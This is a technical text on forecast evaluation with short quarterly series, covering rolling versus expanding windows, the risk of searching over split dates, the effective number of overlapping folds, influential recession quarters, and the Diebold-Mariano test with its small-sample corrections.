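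Inoue and colleagues tested their method for choosing the window on American quarterly data, forecasting the years 1984 to 2014, and had mixed results. Compared with a fixed window of 40 quarters, the selected windows often reduced the root mean squared error for output growth one quarter ahead, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. They hardly helped for inflation at short horizons, and tests found little sign that the coefficients in the inflation models had changed. The method also did less well in the recession of 2007–09, which Inoue and colleagues think a single outlier may explain. Most series began in 1960, so about 96 quarters were available for even the first forecast. With only 80 quarters in total, it would probably be hard to improve on a fixed window of 40 with this method.

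### Averaging over windows

Averaging forecasts from several windows requires no estimate of when or how much the series changed. In the shift example with d = 0.3, the equally weighted average of the forecasts from all windows of 9 to 80 quarters has an excess loss of 0.039, compared with 0.043 for the best single window. A single window gives equal weight to every observation in it and none to the rest, while the average gives more weight to recent observations, which are in every window, than to the oldest, which are in only a few.

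Clark and McCracken proposed a simpler version in 2009, combining a rolling forecast with an expanding one. In the example, an equal mix of the forecasts from the last 20 quarters and from all 80 has an excess loss of 0.035. This is nearly the lowest value any weighting of the old and new data could reach, but it depends on the short window happening to start at the shift. A mix of the last 40 quarters and all 80 has an excess loss of 0.051, slightly worse than the 40-quarter window alone.

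Averaging over all windows is less suitable when there was no shift or a large one. Without a shift, its excess loss is 0.020, against 0.013 for the full sample. After a shift of d = 1, its excess loss is 0.23, against 0.05 for a window that starts at the shift. Pesaran and Timmermann similarly found that pooling does well after small breaks, but that estimating the break date works better after large ones.

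With 80 quarters of data, averaging over windows is the easiest of these methods to justify, because the analyst has to choose only a minimum window length. The analyst should evaluate the average as a separate method and rebuild it at every origin. At the first origin in the running example, the average can cover windows of only up to 40 quarters, while the deployed version will cover windows of up to 80. The early scores therefore provide little evidence about how the longest windows perform.

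A longer window also makes forecasts steadier. When a rolling average of m observations moves forward by one quarter, it gains one observation and loses another, so the change has a standard deviation of √(2v)/m. With v = 1, this is 0.07 for m = 20 and 0.035 for m = 40. For an expanding average that has reached 80 quarters, the standard deviation is only about 0.012. Zanotti (2025) found that refitting models less often preserved or improved the consistency of their forecasts. That study compared refitting schedules for models trained on thousands of series, so it is only indirect evidence on rolling versus expanding windows for a single series.

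### Seasonal models need longer windows

Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a minimum window of two to three times the number of parameters. The quarterly regression with four lags and four seasonal terms has eight coefficients, so it needs 16 to 24 usable rows. The lags use up the first four quarters, so the minimum window is 20 to 28 quarters. This minimum is not a good target, because by the earlier formula, estimating eight coefficients from 24 rows still adds 53 percent to the expected loss.

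Seasonal terms need a lot of data because each one is estimated from only one observation per year. Two full years give each seasonal mean two observations, the fewest that can separate a seasonal effect from noise at all. In a model with only four seasonal means, a window of m quarters gives each mean m/4 observations, so the first term of the excess loss becomes 4v/m. With two years of data, this term alone is half the noise variance.

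The best window can also be longer for a seasonal model. Suppose all four seasonal means rose by 0.3 twenty quarters ago. The excess loss is then 0.20 with a window of 20 quarters, 0.12 with 40 and 0.10 with 80. With the same shift, the best window was 28 quarters for a single mean, but it is the whole series for four seasonal means. A short rolling window is therefore harder to justify for a seasonal model than for a simple one, unless the seasonal pattern itself has changed. One alternative is to estimate the seasonal pattern from all the data available at the origin and only the current level from a shorter window.

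### Why the verdict can depend on the window

Published comparisons use windows of very different lengths. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) lists exchange-rate studies with windows of 42, 45, 59 and 104 quarters and others with windows of 93, 120 and 216 months. Most forecasting papers report results for only one window length.

The ranking of two forecasts sometimes depends on the window length. Suppose a series has a constant mean μ, and an analyst compares a forecast of zero with the average of the last R observations. The forecast of zero has an excess loss of μ² and the average has an excess loss of v/R. With v = 1 and μ = 0.158, the two are equal at R = 40. The forecast of zero is more accurate with shorter windows and the average is more accurate with longer ones, so an analyst can correctly reach different rankings at different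 window lengths. Rossi and Inoue use this case to show that a hypothesis of equal accuracy at a given window, such as Giacomini and White's, may hold at only one window. For that hypothesis, their test uses the smallest statistic over the windows and rejects only if the forecasts differ significantly at every one.

Changing R usually changes the test period too. In the 80-quarter example, the test period includes the pandemic year, 2020, if R = 40 but not if R = 60. If the best model differs between the two, the reason may be the length of the estimation window or the absence of 2020 from the test. Testing every window length on the same target quarters would show which.

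The result can also change by chance, in which case an analyst who tries enough windows will probably find one that favours their preferred model. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, notes that strategic data mining can affect even out-of-sample evaluation in finite samples.

### Searching over split dates

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, measured how much searching over split dates raises the rate of false findings. In simulations, they compared a benchmark model to the same model with useless predictors added, estimating both on an expanding window. They ran a standard test of predictive accuracy at every split date between 10 and 90 percent of the sample and kept the smallest p-value. With 80 quarters of data, the first window would range from 8 to 72 quarters.

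| Extra predictors | False rejections at the 10% level | At the 5% level | At the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 15% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 31% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 38% | 22% | 5.5% |

Even a search confined to split dates between 80 and 90 percent of the sample raised the false rejection rate at the 5 percent level above 10 percent. In the example, those dates leave only 8 to 16 quarters for testing. Short test samples are the most exposed because moving the split date changes a larger share of their observations, which gives the analyst more nearly independent chances of a lucky result. If the split moves from quarter 8 to quarter 16, the test sample shrinks from 72 quarters to 64, and the average losses over the two samples have a correlation of about 0.94, assuming independent losses. If it moves from quarter 64 to quarter 72, the test sample shrinks from 16 quarters to 8, and the correlation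 is only about 0.71.

The location of the smallest p-value is informative for the same reason. It tended to be late in the sample when the extra predictor was useless and early when the predictor was strong. A model that beats its benchmark only in the last two or three years therefore deserves more suspicion than one that does so over a long test period.

Hansen and Timmermann also derive how the power of the test depends on the split. Take the sum of the benchmark's losses minus those of the larger model, divided by the noise variance. If the single extra predictor is useless and the noise variance is constant, this sum behaves in large samples like

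√(1 − λ)(Z₁² − Z₂²) + log λ,

where λ is the share of the sample before the split date and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The term log λ is negative because the larger model has to estimate a coefficient it does not need. With t observations this costs about v/t per forecast, which adds up to 0.69v over quarters 41 to 80 and matches log 0.5.

Subtracting log λ and dividing by √(1 − λ) gives a statistic with the same distribution at every split date. A useful predictor raises this statistic on average by an amount proportional to √(1 − λ), so an earlier split gives a stronger signal. Compared with a split at quarter 40, the average increase is 18 percent larger at quarter 24 and 29 percent smaller at quarter 60. But this test checks only whether the extra coefficient is zero. For an analyst who wants to know which model will forecast better with 80 observations, an early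 split worsens the learning-curve bias.

Their two applications show how much the split date can matter. The first used monthly American stock returns from 1926 to 2010. With the default spread (the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds) as predictor, p-values were consistently below 5 to 10 percent if the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. With earlier or later starts, the results were not significant at conventional levels. The smallest p-value was 0.034, but it rose above 0.10 after correction for the search over split dates. With the dividend yield as predictor, the smallest p-value was below 0.001, and the result remained significant after the correction.

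The second application added four factors, extracted from 131 economic series, to an autoregression for monthly inflation. Test periods that began in the 1970s gave p-values close to 1. The p-values fell for periods that began after American monetary policy changed in 1979, and many were below 0.10. The smallest was about 0.02, which is not significant at the 5 percent level after correction. Discarding the data from before 1983, in case the policy change had distorted the result, gave a smallest p-value of 0.035, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level after correction.

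### Tests that allow for the search

Hansen and Timmermann's correction keeps the smallest p-value but compares it with a lower threshold. For a true 5 percent test, the smallest p-value has to be below 1.3 percent with one extra predictor and below 1.1 percent with two.

Rossi and Inoue compute a test statistic at every window length from 15 to 85 percent of the sample, or 12 to 68 quarters in the example, and then take either the largest or the average. Their method covers both rolling and expanding windows, and pairs of models in which neither contains the other. For such pairs, the usual two-sided 5 percent threshold is 1.96. The largest statistic has to exceed 2.75, which would give a p-value of about 0.6 percent at a single window. The average of the absolute statistics has to exceed only 1.74, because an average varies less than its components.

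Their simulations confirm the need for a correction. With 200 observations and no true difference, choosing the best of all windows from 30 to 170 gave false rejections in 18 to 25 percent of samples, depending on the type of test. Choosing the best of only five windows still gave 13 to 15 percent. The problem persists in large samples, so a longer series would not protect an analyst who searches for the best window.

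The higher threshold makes real differences harder to detect. If a two-sided test at one preset window would detect a difference 80 percent of the time, raising its threshold to 2.75 would lower that to about 52 percent, although the other windows offer further chances to detect it. In one of Rossi and Inoue's simulations, neither model contained the other, and one had an advantage for the first 120 of 200 observations. A test using a single window of 40 detected a difference in 52 percent of samples. A test using the largest statistic did so in 30 percent, and one using the average in 5 percent, no more than the nominal rate of false rejections.

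However, a search can find an advantage that a badly chosen single window misses. In another simulation, the larger model added one predictor to the smaller model, and that predictor was useful only for the first 80 of 200 observations. A single window of 80 detected the difference in 23 percent of samples, because the test period began just as the predictor stopped working. The largest statistic detected it in 94 percent and the average in 65 percent.

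The same thing seems to happen with exchange rates. Rossi and Inoue compared two economic models with a forecast of no change, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008. One model used the interest-rate difference between two countries. The other used their inflation rates and output gaps, following the rule central banks are thought to use to set interest rates. With a single window of 120 months, 4 of the 17 combinations of model and country beat the forecast of no change at the 5 percent level. The count rose to 13 when the test used the largest statistic across window lengths, but was still 4 when it used the average. The models tended to succeed with short windows, which Rossi and Inoue attribute to relations that change over time.

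A significant largest statistic, as in these 13 cases, means that the model had predictive ability at some window, but a forecaster at the time would not have known which one. The low count for the average suggests that the gains were confined to a fairly narrow range of windows in most cases. Running 17 tests is also a search over countries and models, which the correction for windows does not cover.

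With 80 quarters, the corrected tests can be unreliable as well as weak. When neither model contained the other and the horizon was four quarters, Rossi and Inoue's tests almost never rejected a true hypothesis in samples of 50 or 100, instead of the intended 5 percent of the time. Tests that reject this rarely will probably miss most real differences too. Rossi and Inoue's tests of a larger model against a smaller one nested in it did better, with false rejection rates of about 5 to 9 percent at the same horizon. Those tests took their thresholds from simulated data rather than a table.

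Persistent predictors cause the opposite problem. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, simulated a predictor that moves as slowly as the ratio of dividends to stock prices. Even with 1,200 observations, Rossi and Inoue's 5 percent tests, using the tabulated thresholds, falsely rejected 9.8 percent of the time for the average statistic and 13.3 percent for the largest. Interest rates and unemployment are similarly persistent, so the tabulated thresholds may be too low for many economic series. Kolev and Karapandza instead take their thresholds from 9,999 artificial samples with the same persistence in the predictor but no predictability.

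They also recommend plotting the p-value for every split date, so that readers can see how much a conclusion depends on the choice. For the 21 predictors of stock returns they studied, moving the split date was often enough to make a predictor look useful or useless. Such a plot is easy to produce for 80 quarters.

An analyst who fixes the window and the split date before looking at any forecast errors can keep the ordinary threshold. For a series this short, that is usually better than searching over windows and split dates and then correcting for the search. Fixing them in advance offers less protection on a well-known series because, as Hansen and Timmermann point out, earlier researchers may have tried many split dates and influenced which one now seems natural.

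## How much evidence a given number of folds contains

With a window of 40 quarters and a horizon of four, the running example has 37 folds, but they provide much less evidence than 37 independent tests would. Neighbouring folds forecast overlapping periods, so one surprising quarter affects several errors. If the series is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock, the 37 folds provide about as much evidence as 14 independent ones. In real data, a single extreme quarter can also influence the result more than all the others together.

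### The variance of an average loss

Suppose that each of P losses has variance s² and that losses k folds apart have correlation ρₖ. The variance of their sum consists of P variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of folds. Since P − k pairs lie k folds apart, dividing by P² gives

variance of the average = (s²/P)[1 + 2Σ(1 − k/P)ρₖ],

where k runs from 1 to P − 1. For independent losses the square bracket equals 1. If P is large compared with the lags at which losses correlate, the factor 1 − k/P hardly matters and the variance is about S/P, where

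S = s²(1 + 2Σρₖ)

is the long-run variance. This approximation needs stationary losses. As Li points out, a rolling window of fixed length meets that condition exactly if the series is stationary. An expanding window meets it only approximately, because its models change slowly as the window grows.

The effective number of folds is P divided by the term in square brackets. It is the number of independent folds whose average would have the same variance. Positive correlations make it smaller than P, but it can exceed P if some correlations are negative, as when a large loss tends to precede a small one. In *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, Zięba (2010) found the variance formula in papers from as early as 1935 and ten other names for the effective number, many of them from meteorology.

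### Thirty-seven overlapping folds

A random walk forecast repeats the last value, so it needs no fitting. Its error four quarters ahead is the sum of the next four shocks. For the fold with its origin at quarter 40, these are the shocks of quarters 41 to 44, and for the next fold, they are those of quarters 42 to 45. The two folds share three of their four shocks, so their errors correlate at 0.75. Errors two and three folds apart correlate at 0.5 and 0.25, and errors four or more folds apart share no shocks.

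Squared errors are less correlated than the errors themselves. If X and Y are normal with mean zero, equal variance and correlation ρ, then Y equals ρX plus an independent part. Only the term ρ²X² in Y² is correlated with X², so the squares have correlation ρ². The three correlations become 0.5625, 0.25 and 0.0625. With P = 37, the term in square brackets is 2.68, and 37/2.68 is 13.8.

The variance of a squared normal error is twice the square of its mean. The average of the 37 squared errors, which are equivalent to 13.8 independent ones, therefore has a standard error of √(2/13.8), or 38 percent of the true mean squared error. Treating the folds as independent would give 23 percent.

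Taking the correlations from the overlap, as here, is safer than estimating them all from the losses. If the analyst puts all 36 sample autocorrelations into the formula for S, the result is always zero, because deviations from a sample average sum to zero.

### When a smaller step adds information

The same calculation for other steps gives:

| Step s | Folds | Effective number of folds |
|---|---|---|
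| 1 | 37 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 19 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 13 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.0 |

Going from a step of 4 to a step of 1 takes nearly four times as many fits and cuts the standard error by 15 percent. A step of 2 gives most of that reduction. In long evaluation samples, a step of 1 multiplies the effective number by 3h²/(2h² + 1) compared with a step of h, which is always less than 1.5. Alexopoulos, Goldsman and Wilson (2011), in *Overlapping Batch Means*, describe the same limit in computer simulation, where analysts estimate a variance from the averages of successive blocks of output. The estimate from overlapping blocks has about two thirds the variance of the estimate from separate blocks.

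More frequent data do not raise the limit on how much evidence the folds contain. If the example series were monthly over the same twenty years, a window of 120 months and a horizon of 12 months would give 109 folds, with an effective number of 14.0. Zięba makes the general point that sampling a fixed period ever more densely cannot keep adding information about the mean.

A smaller step helps more if shocks fade. Suppose that each shock halves every quarter. The 37 folds are then worth about 23 independent folds, against 10 for a step of 4. In an extreme case, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) evaluated 61 weather forecasts, started six days apart, at a horizon of 35 days. Neighbouring forecasts had 29 days in common, but their errors correlated at only 0.08. By Zięba's approximation for a first-order autoregression, n(1 − a)/(1 + a), the 61 forecasts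 are worth about 52 independent ones.

At a horizon of one quarter, forecasts from successive origins do not overlap. If the squared errors are independent, a step of 1 gives 40 effective folds and a step of 4 gives only 10. At a horizon of four quarters, overlapping folds add nothing when measuring the bias of a random walk forecast. The precision of the average error depends on the correlations between errors (0.75, 0.5 and 0.25), not on their squares, so the 37 folds are equivalent to 9.6 independent ones.

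Comparisons between two forecasts can fall anywhere in this range. The loss differential is one forecast's loss minus the other's for the same target. For squared errors, it equals twice the gap between the two forecasts, multiplied by the error of the forecast halfway between them. If that error behaves like the random walk's and the gap is constant, the loss differentials correlate as strongly as the errors, so the 37 folds again count as 9.6 independent ones. If the gap changes sign at random from quarter to quarter, the loss differentials don't correlate and the folds count as 37. Two models refitted to almost the same data will often disagree in the same direction for several quarters, so 9.6 is the more cautious figure.

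On one short series the extra fits usually take little computing time, so a step of 1 is a sensible default. For a model that takes hours to fit, a step of 2 loses little evidence at a horizon of four. When shocks persist, steps much shorter than the horizon mostly add computation.

### Other reasons why losses move together

Overlap between forecast periods explains correlation between errors only up to h − 1 quarters apart. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) restates the standard result that the errors of optimal forecasts h periods ahead are uncorrelated at lags of h or more. Real models are not optimal, however, and Ashley (2003) notes in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements* that even the errors of one-period-ahead forecasts are often correlated, because models have the wrong form or the relationships in the data change.

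Neighbouring folds also share 39 of their 40 training quarters, but this need not make their errors strongly correlated. Suppose the observations are independent and the forecast for the next quarter is the average of the last 40. The shared observations contribute a positive correlation between neighbouring errors, but the first fold's target is also in the second fold's training window, which contributes a negative correlation of nearly the same size. No two of the 40 errors have a correlation larger than 0.025 in absolute value.

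An outlier in the training data does more harm. A quarterly value ten standard deviations above the mean raises this forecast by 0.25 standard deviations until that value leaves the window ten years later. *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (2024) describes such an effect after the pandemic, when models trained on abnormal quarters were used to forecast quarters with different dynamics.

Volatility is another cause. Calm and turbulent periods tend to last, so large squared errors cluster even if the errors themselves are uncorrelated. Suppose squared errors one quarter apart have a correlation of 0.2, which shrinks by a tenth with each further quarter. Forty one-quarter folds then contain only about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. When a model fails to foresee a recession, several successive forecasts are also likely to be too high for the same reason.

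### One quarter can decide the result

Suppose a model's squared error is 1 in 39 quarters and 100 in one other. The average is 3.5, and the single quarter accounts for 72 percent of it. A second model, with a squared error of 1.2 in the same 39 quarters and 60 in the other, averages 2.7, so it ranks first even though it was less accurate in 39 of the 40 quarters. At a horizon of four quarters, one such shock to a random walk would affect the errors in four folds.

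Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, found much the same with euro-area GDP growth. His dynamic factor model extracts a common movement from GDP and five monthly indicators. He compared it with the historical mean and an autoregression over 59 quarters, from the start of 2006 to the third quarter of 2020. The mean squared errors were:

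| Quarters | Historical mean | Factor model | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 in expansions | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| 11 in recessions before 2020 | 2.146 | 0.577 | 1.959 |
| All 56 to the end of 2019 | 0.474 | 0.184 | 0.449 |
| All 59 | 5.859 | 2.209 | 17.944 |

Over the full period, the factor model's mean squared error was 62 percent lower than that of the historical mean, but in expansions it was 33 percent higher. The three 2020 quarters account for about 92 percent of the total squared error of both forecasts.

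The autoregression's result depends on a single forecast. After GDP collapsed in the second quarter of 2020, the model's re-estimated coefficients implied explosive growth or decline, and it predicted a fall of 17.8 percent for the third quarter, when GDP actually rose by 12.7 percent. That error accounts for nearly nine tenths of the autoregression's total error. Without that quarter, the autoregression would have been more accurate than the historical mean over the full period.

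The pattern also appears in data from before the pandemic. Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, compared factor models with autoregressions on 216 American quarterly series, with forecasts for 1985 to 2018. The factor models' gains in accuracy were typically large in recessions and not statistically significant in expansions. For at least two thirds of the series, the full-sample comparison overstated the factor model's relative accuracy in expansions and understated it in recessions.

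A single quarter can change the result of a test even without a recession. Ashley describes two models of American wheat consumption tested on 16 quarters. One model's mean squared error was 19 percent lower than the other's. Both models had one outlying error, in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15 percent and no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

### Dropping, shrinking or separating extreme quarters

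Siliverstovs complains that many studies simply averaged the 2008–09 recession in with all other periods. The errors of 2020 were too large to treat this way, and researchers have handled them in several ways. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) ends its main evaluation in December 2019. An appendix covers 2020 to 2022 but, for simplicity, leaves out March to June 2020. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), on Singapore's GDP, gives errors for the whole period, for the periods before, during and after the pandemic, and for all quarters outside the pandemic. *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (2024), on China's GDP, gives results for the full period and for 2020–22 separately.

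Dropping the extreme quarters changes what the average estimates. In the example with one squared error of 100, the average falls from 3.5 to 1, which is the expected loss in ordinary times. That may be enough for a forecaster who would overrule the model in a crisis anyway. For others, it omits a real part of the risk, though the full average also measures that risk badly. If quarters are independent, one crisis in 40 quarters gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true frequency of crises from about one in 1,600 quarters to one in 8. The expected loss could then be anywhere from 1.1 to 14.

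An analyst who drops quarters should choose them by date, drop them for every model, and also report the full average. Choosing them after seeing which model benefits would be another search for a favourable result. The forecast horizon also affects which quarters to drop. In *Forecasting Company Fundamentals*, the forecasts reached one year ahead, so the pandemic already affected folds that started in the second quarter of 2019.

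Removing the 2020 targets leaves 2020 in the training data. In the running example, 20 of the 37 folds have at least one quarter of 2020 in their estimation windows. Whether to keep those quarters for fitting is a separate decision, and keeping them can help. Siliverstovs's factor model predicted growth of 5.1 percent for the third quarter of 2020 with re-estimated coefficients and 2.7 percent with coefficients frozen at their pre-pandemic values. Actual growth was 12.7 percent, far above both forecasts.

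A loss that grows more slowly than squared error keeps every quarter in the average but limits the influence of any one quarter. With absolute errors, the example has 39 errors of 1 and one of 10, which average 1.2, and the extreme quarter contributes 20 percent of the total instead of 72 percent. But absolute error gives little weight to a model's failure in a crisis. If large errors are disproportionately costly, squared error may describe the user's losses better, even if its average is noisy.

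Siliverstovs prefers to report forecast accuracy separately for expansions and recessions. In *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements*, he calculates that the historical mean's squared error was 371 times as large in recessions as in expansions, up from 32.5 times before the pandemic. When errors differ this much, a single average gives little information about accuracy in either phase.

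Results reported separately for a crisis can favour a forecaster who always predicts one. This problem is known as the forecaster's dilemma, and it is why *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) treats its results for 2020–23 as illustrative only. Suppose growth is 0.5 percent in ordinary quarters and −10 percent in a crisis. A forecaster who always predicts −5 has a squared error of 25 in the crisis, against 110 for one who always predicts 0.5, and so looks better on crisis quarters alone. In ordinary quarters the first forecaster's squared error is 30 and the second's is zero, so results for both kinds of quarter need to be reported together. An analyst can also avoid the dilemma by grouping folds according to something known at the forecast origin, such as a fall in a business survey.

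Recession results also rest on few events. Siliverstovs's 14 recession quarters come from three episodes. Growth over four quarters stays low for some time after a recession ends, so at longer horizons Siliverstovs and Wochner extend each recession by h − 1 quarters. Reporting recession results separately, next to the full average, seems better than dropping those quarters, because readers can then decide how much weight a crisis deserves.

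### Arranging and reporting the folds

The folds should cover the four quarters of the year about equally. A step of 1 does this, but a step of 4 tests the same quarter every year. *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* found that companies' operating cash flow was hardest to predict for the last quarter of the year. If the expected squared error is 2 in fourth quarters and 1 in the others, the true average is 1.25. A step of 4, which here tests only fourth quarters, would give an estimate of 2. A step of 1 would give 1.27, because ten of its 37 targets are fourth quarters.

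Forecasting several horizons from each origin adds errors without adding folds. For a random walk, the errors at three and four quarters ahead share three shocks, and their squares have a correlation of 0.75. If the analyst divides each squared error by its expected value, the average over horizons one to four contains as much information as 1.6 independent errors. Without this scaling, the four-quarter error accounts for 40 percent of the expected sum of squared errors and the one-quarter error for only 10 percent.

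Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, used 1,307 errors from forecasts of German annual growth. The forecasts were made at many dates for each year, so the errors cover only about 32 years. In their model, two errors are independent if their periods from forecast to target do not overlap, and errors for the same year form a dependent cluster. They doubt that large-sample theory is accurate with so few clusters.

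Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of folds. If the losses are independent, this number equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Weights that rise in equal steps from 1 to 40 make 40 folds equivalent to about 30 equally weighted ones. With a rolling window, the early folds use as much data as the late ones, so the only reason to give them less weight is that they are old. With an expanding window, the early folds come from weaker models, but the correction by Brooks and colleagues is mild. For the eight-predictor regression, its weights average roughly 0.8 for the first fold and 0.9 for the last before rescaling, so it reduces precision only a little, and less than dropping the early folds would.

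An average also doesn't show when the losses occurred. Siliverstovs recommends plotting the running total of the loss differentials from the first fold onwards, a method he credits to Welch and Goyal. The line slopes steadily if one model is consistently better and jumps if a few quarters determine the ranking. For the two hypothetical models above, the running total of the rival's losses minus the first model's rises by 0.2 in each ordinary quarter and drops by 40 in the extreme one.

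He adds a second plot, which shows how many quarters the ranking depends on. It sorts the quarters by absolute loss differential, smallest first, and recomputes the ratio of the mean squared errors as each quarter is added. In the same example, the ratio of the rival's mean squared error to the first model's stays at 1.2 for 39 quarters and falls to 0.77 when the last is added.

The plots need careful reading, because a running total of pure noise also drifts. If 40 independent loss differentials have mean zero and standard deviation 1, their total has a standard deviation of 6.3, and the line can slope one way for years by chance. Extreme values can also make the rest of a plot look flat, so *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (2026) adds an enlarged view that cuts off the pandemic errors. With 37 folds, the analyst can print every origin, forecast and outcome in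 a table, so that readers can apply a different loss or leave out a quarter.

### Why there is no universal minimum

The number of folds needed depends on the size of the difference to detect and how much the loss differentials vary. For an average difference d to be twice its standard error, the effective number of folds has to be 4v/d², where v is the variance of one loss differential. In the earlier comparison of regressions with two and eight predictors, v was about 1.2. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would then take about 19 effective folds. Detecting the actual difference at 80 observations, 0.025, would take more than 7,000.

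Correlation in the errors also changes the requirement. Ashley simulated pairs of forecasts with equal true accuracy to see how large a gap could arise by chance. With 40 normally distributed errors per model and no correlation between models or over time, one model's error variance had to be 70 percent larger than the other's to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the two models' errors correlated at 0.9, 27 percent was enough, because most of the noise was common to both. If each model's errors also correlated at 0.9 from one quarter to the next, the figure rose to 81 percent.

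Ashley concludes that fewer than about 40 test observations are unlikely to be adequate. This is reasonable for the modest improvements common in economics, but some comparisons need far fewer quarters and others far more. Rare events add a requirement that no formula based on ordinary quarters captures. If each quarter independently has a 1-in-40 chance of a crisis, 36 percent of 40-quarter evaluation samples will contain none.

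## Testing whether one forecast is more accurate than another

One of two forecasts can have a lower average loss over 37 folds by chance. The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, which works for any two series of forecasts and almost any loss function. In small samples, the original test too often indicates a difference when the forecasts are equally accurate, and even corrected versions rarely detect modest gains in accuracy.

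### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test uses only the loss differentials. Its hypothesis is that their expected value is zero, so that the two forecasts have the same expected loss. For P folds with a step of 1, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the average loss differential, d̄.
2. Estimate the long-run variance S of the differentials. The errors of optimal forecasts are uncorrelated at lags of h or more, so Diebold and Mariano used only the first h − 1 sample autocovariances: Ŝ = g₀ + 2(g₁ + … + gₕ₋₁). To get gⱼ, multiply the deviations from d̄ that lie j folds apart, add up the products and divide by P.
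3. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄/√(Ŝ/P).
4. Reject equal accuracy at the 5 percent level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the thresholds for a normal variable.

In the running example, the 37 differentials might average 0.35, with a variance of 0.36 and autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at the first three lags. Then Ŝ is 0.36 × (1 + 2 × 0.9), or 1.01, the standard error is 0.165, and DM is 2.12. An analyst who treated the folds as independent would get a DM of 3.55.

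The test's main assumption is that the loss differentials have a constant mean, a constant variance and autocovariances that depend only on the lag. Anything that raises both losses by the same amount cancels out, so this is less demanding than it sounds. An expanding window violates the assumption slightly. Diebold recommends plotting the differentials and checking them for trends and breaks.

### Why the original test rejects too often

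The variance estimate tends to be too small. Suppose the differentials are independent with variance s². Because every differential is also part of d̄, the product of two different deviations from d̄ has an expected value of −s²/P instead of zero. There are P − j such products at lag j. Adding them up over the first h − 1 lags, and allowing for the same effect on g₀, gives an expected Ŝ of

s² × (P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P.

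With 37 folds and a horizon of four, this is 0.82s². A window of 65 quarters would leave 12 folds, which reduces it to 0.5s².

The estimate can be negative. At a horizon of four, this happens whenever the first three sample autocorrelations add up to less than −0.5. For instance, autocorrelations of 0.1, −0.3 and −0.35 give an Ŝ of −0.1 times the sample variance, so the test statistic is undefined. An estimate just above zero makes a trivial difference look highly significant.

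Another problem is that the estimate omits correlation beyond lag h − 1. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2020) compares forecasts of current-quarter unemployment from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American forecasters, with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test uses no autocovariances for a current-quarter forecast, and it gave a statistic of 2.83. But neighbouring differentials had a correlation of 0.67. An estimate of S that included several lags was about 2.4 times as large, which reduced the statistic to 1.81.

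### Corrections for small samples

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a simple correction in 1997. They multiply DM by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P],

which offsets the downward bias in Ŝ, exactly so for independent differentials. At a horizon of four, the factor is 0.91 for 37 folds and 0.71 for 12. They also take the threshold from the t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. In the numerical example, the statistic falls from 2.12 to 1.92 and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.03, so the difference is no longer significant. With 12 folds, the original statistic would have to exceed 3.11.

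This correction doesn't help with a negative estimate or with correlation at longer lags. Including more lags brings its own problem, because the estimate of S becomes noisier. As *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains, the normal threshold makes no allowance for that noise. "Fixed-smoothing" methods do. Coroneo and Iacone studied two of them:

- The fixed-b method multiplies the autocovariance at lag j by 1 − j/M and ignores lags of M or more. These weights cannot produce a negative variance. With b = M/P, the 5 percent threshold is about 1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³. Coroneo and Iacone set M to the square root of P, rounded down. For 37 folds M is 6, and the threshold is 2.45.
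- The fixed-m method estimates S from the strength of the m slowest cycles in the differentials, those that complete one to m full turns over the sample. The threshold comes from the t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. Coroneo and Iacone set m to the cube root of P, rounded down. For 37 folds m is 3, and the threshold is again 2.45.

*ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) simulated these tests and several others. It compared a forecast of zero with a rolling average, and set the true mean of the series so that both forecasts had the same expected loss. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test wrongly rejected equal accuracy at the 5 percent level, averaged over four window lengths from 25 to 175.

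| Test | P = 25, h = 1 | P = 25, h = 3 | P = 25, h = 12 | P = 75, h = 1 | P = 75, h = 3 | P = 75, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5 | 12.0 | 34.8 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold | 4.8 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Declining weights, normal threshold | 8.8 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Declining weights, fixed-b threshold | 4.1 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

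The original test is acceptable at a horizon of one but rejects too often at longer horizons. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction removes much of this excess, and the fixed-b test removes more, but only with its higher threshold. When Shin and Schor used the same long bandwidth M with the threshold from the normal distribution, the test rejected in 17 percent of samples at P = 25 and h = 3, more often than the original test.

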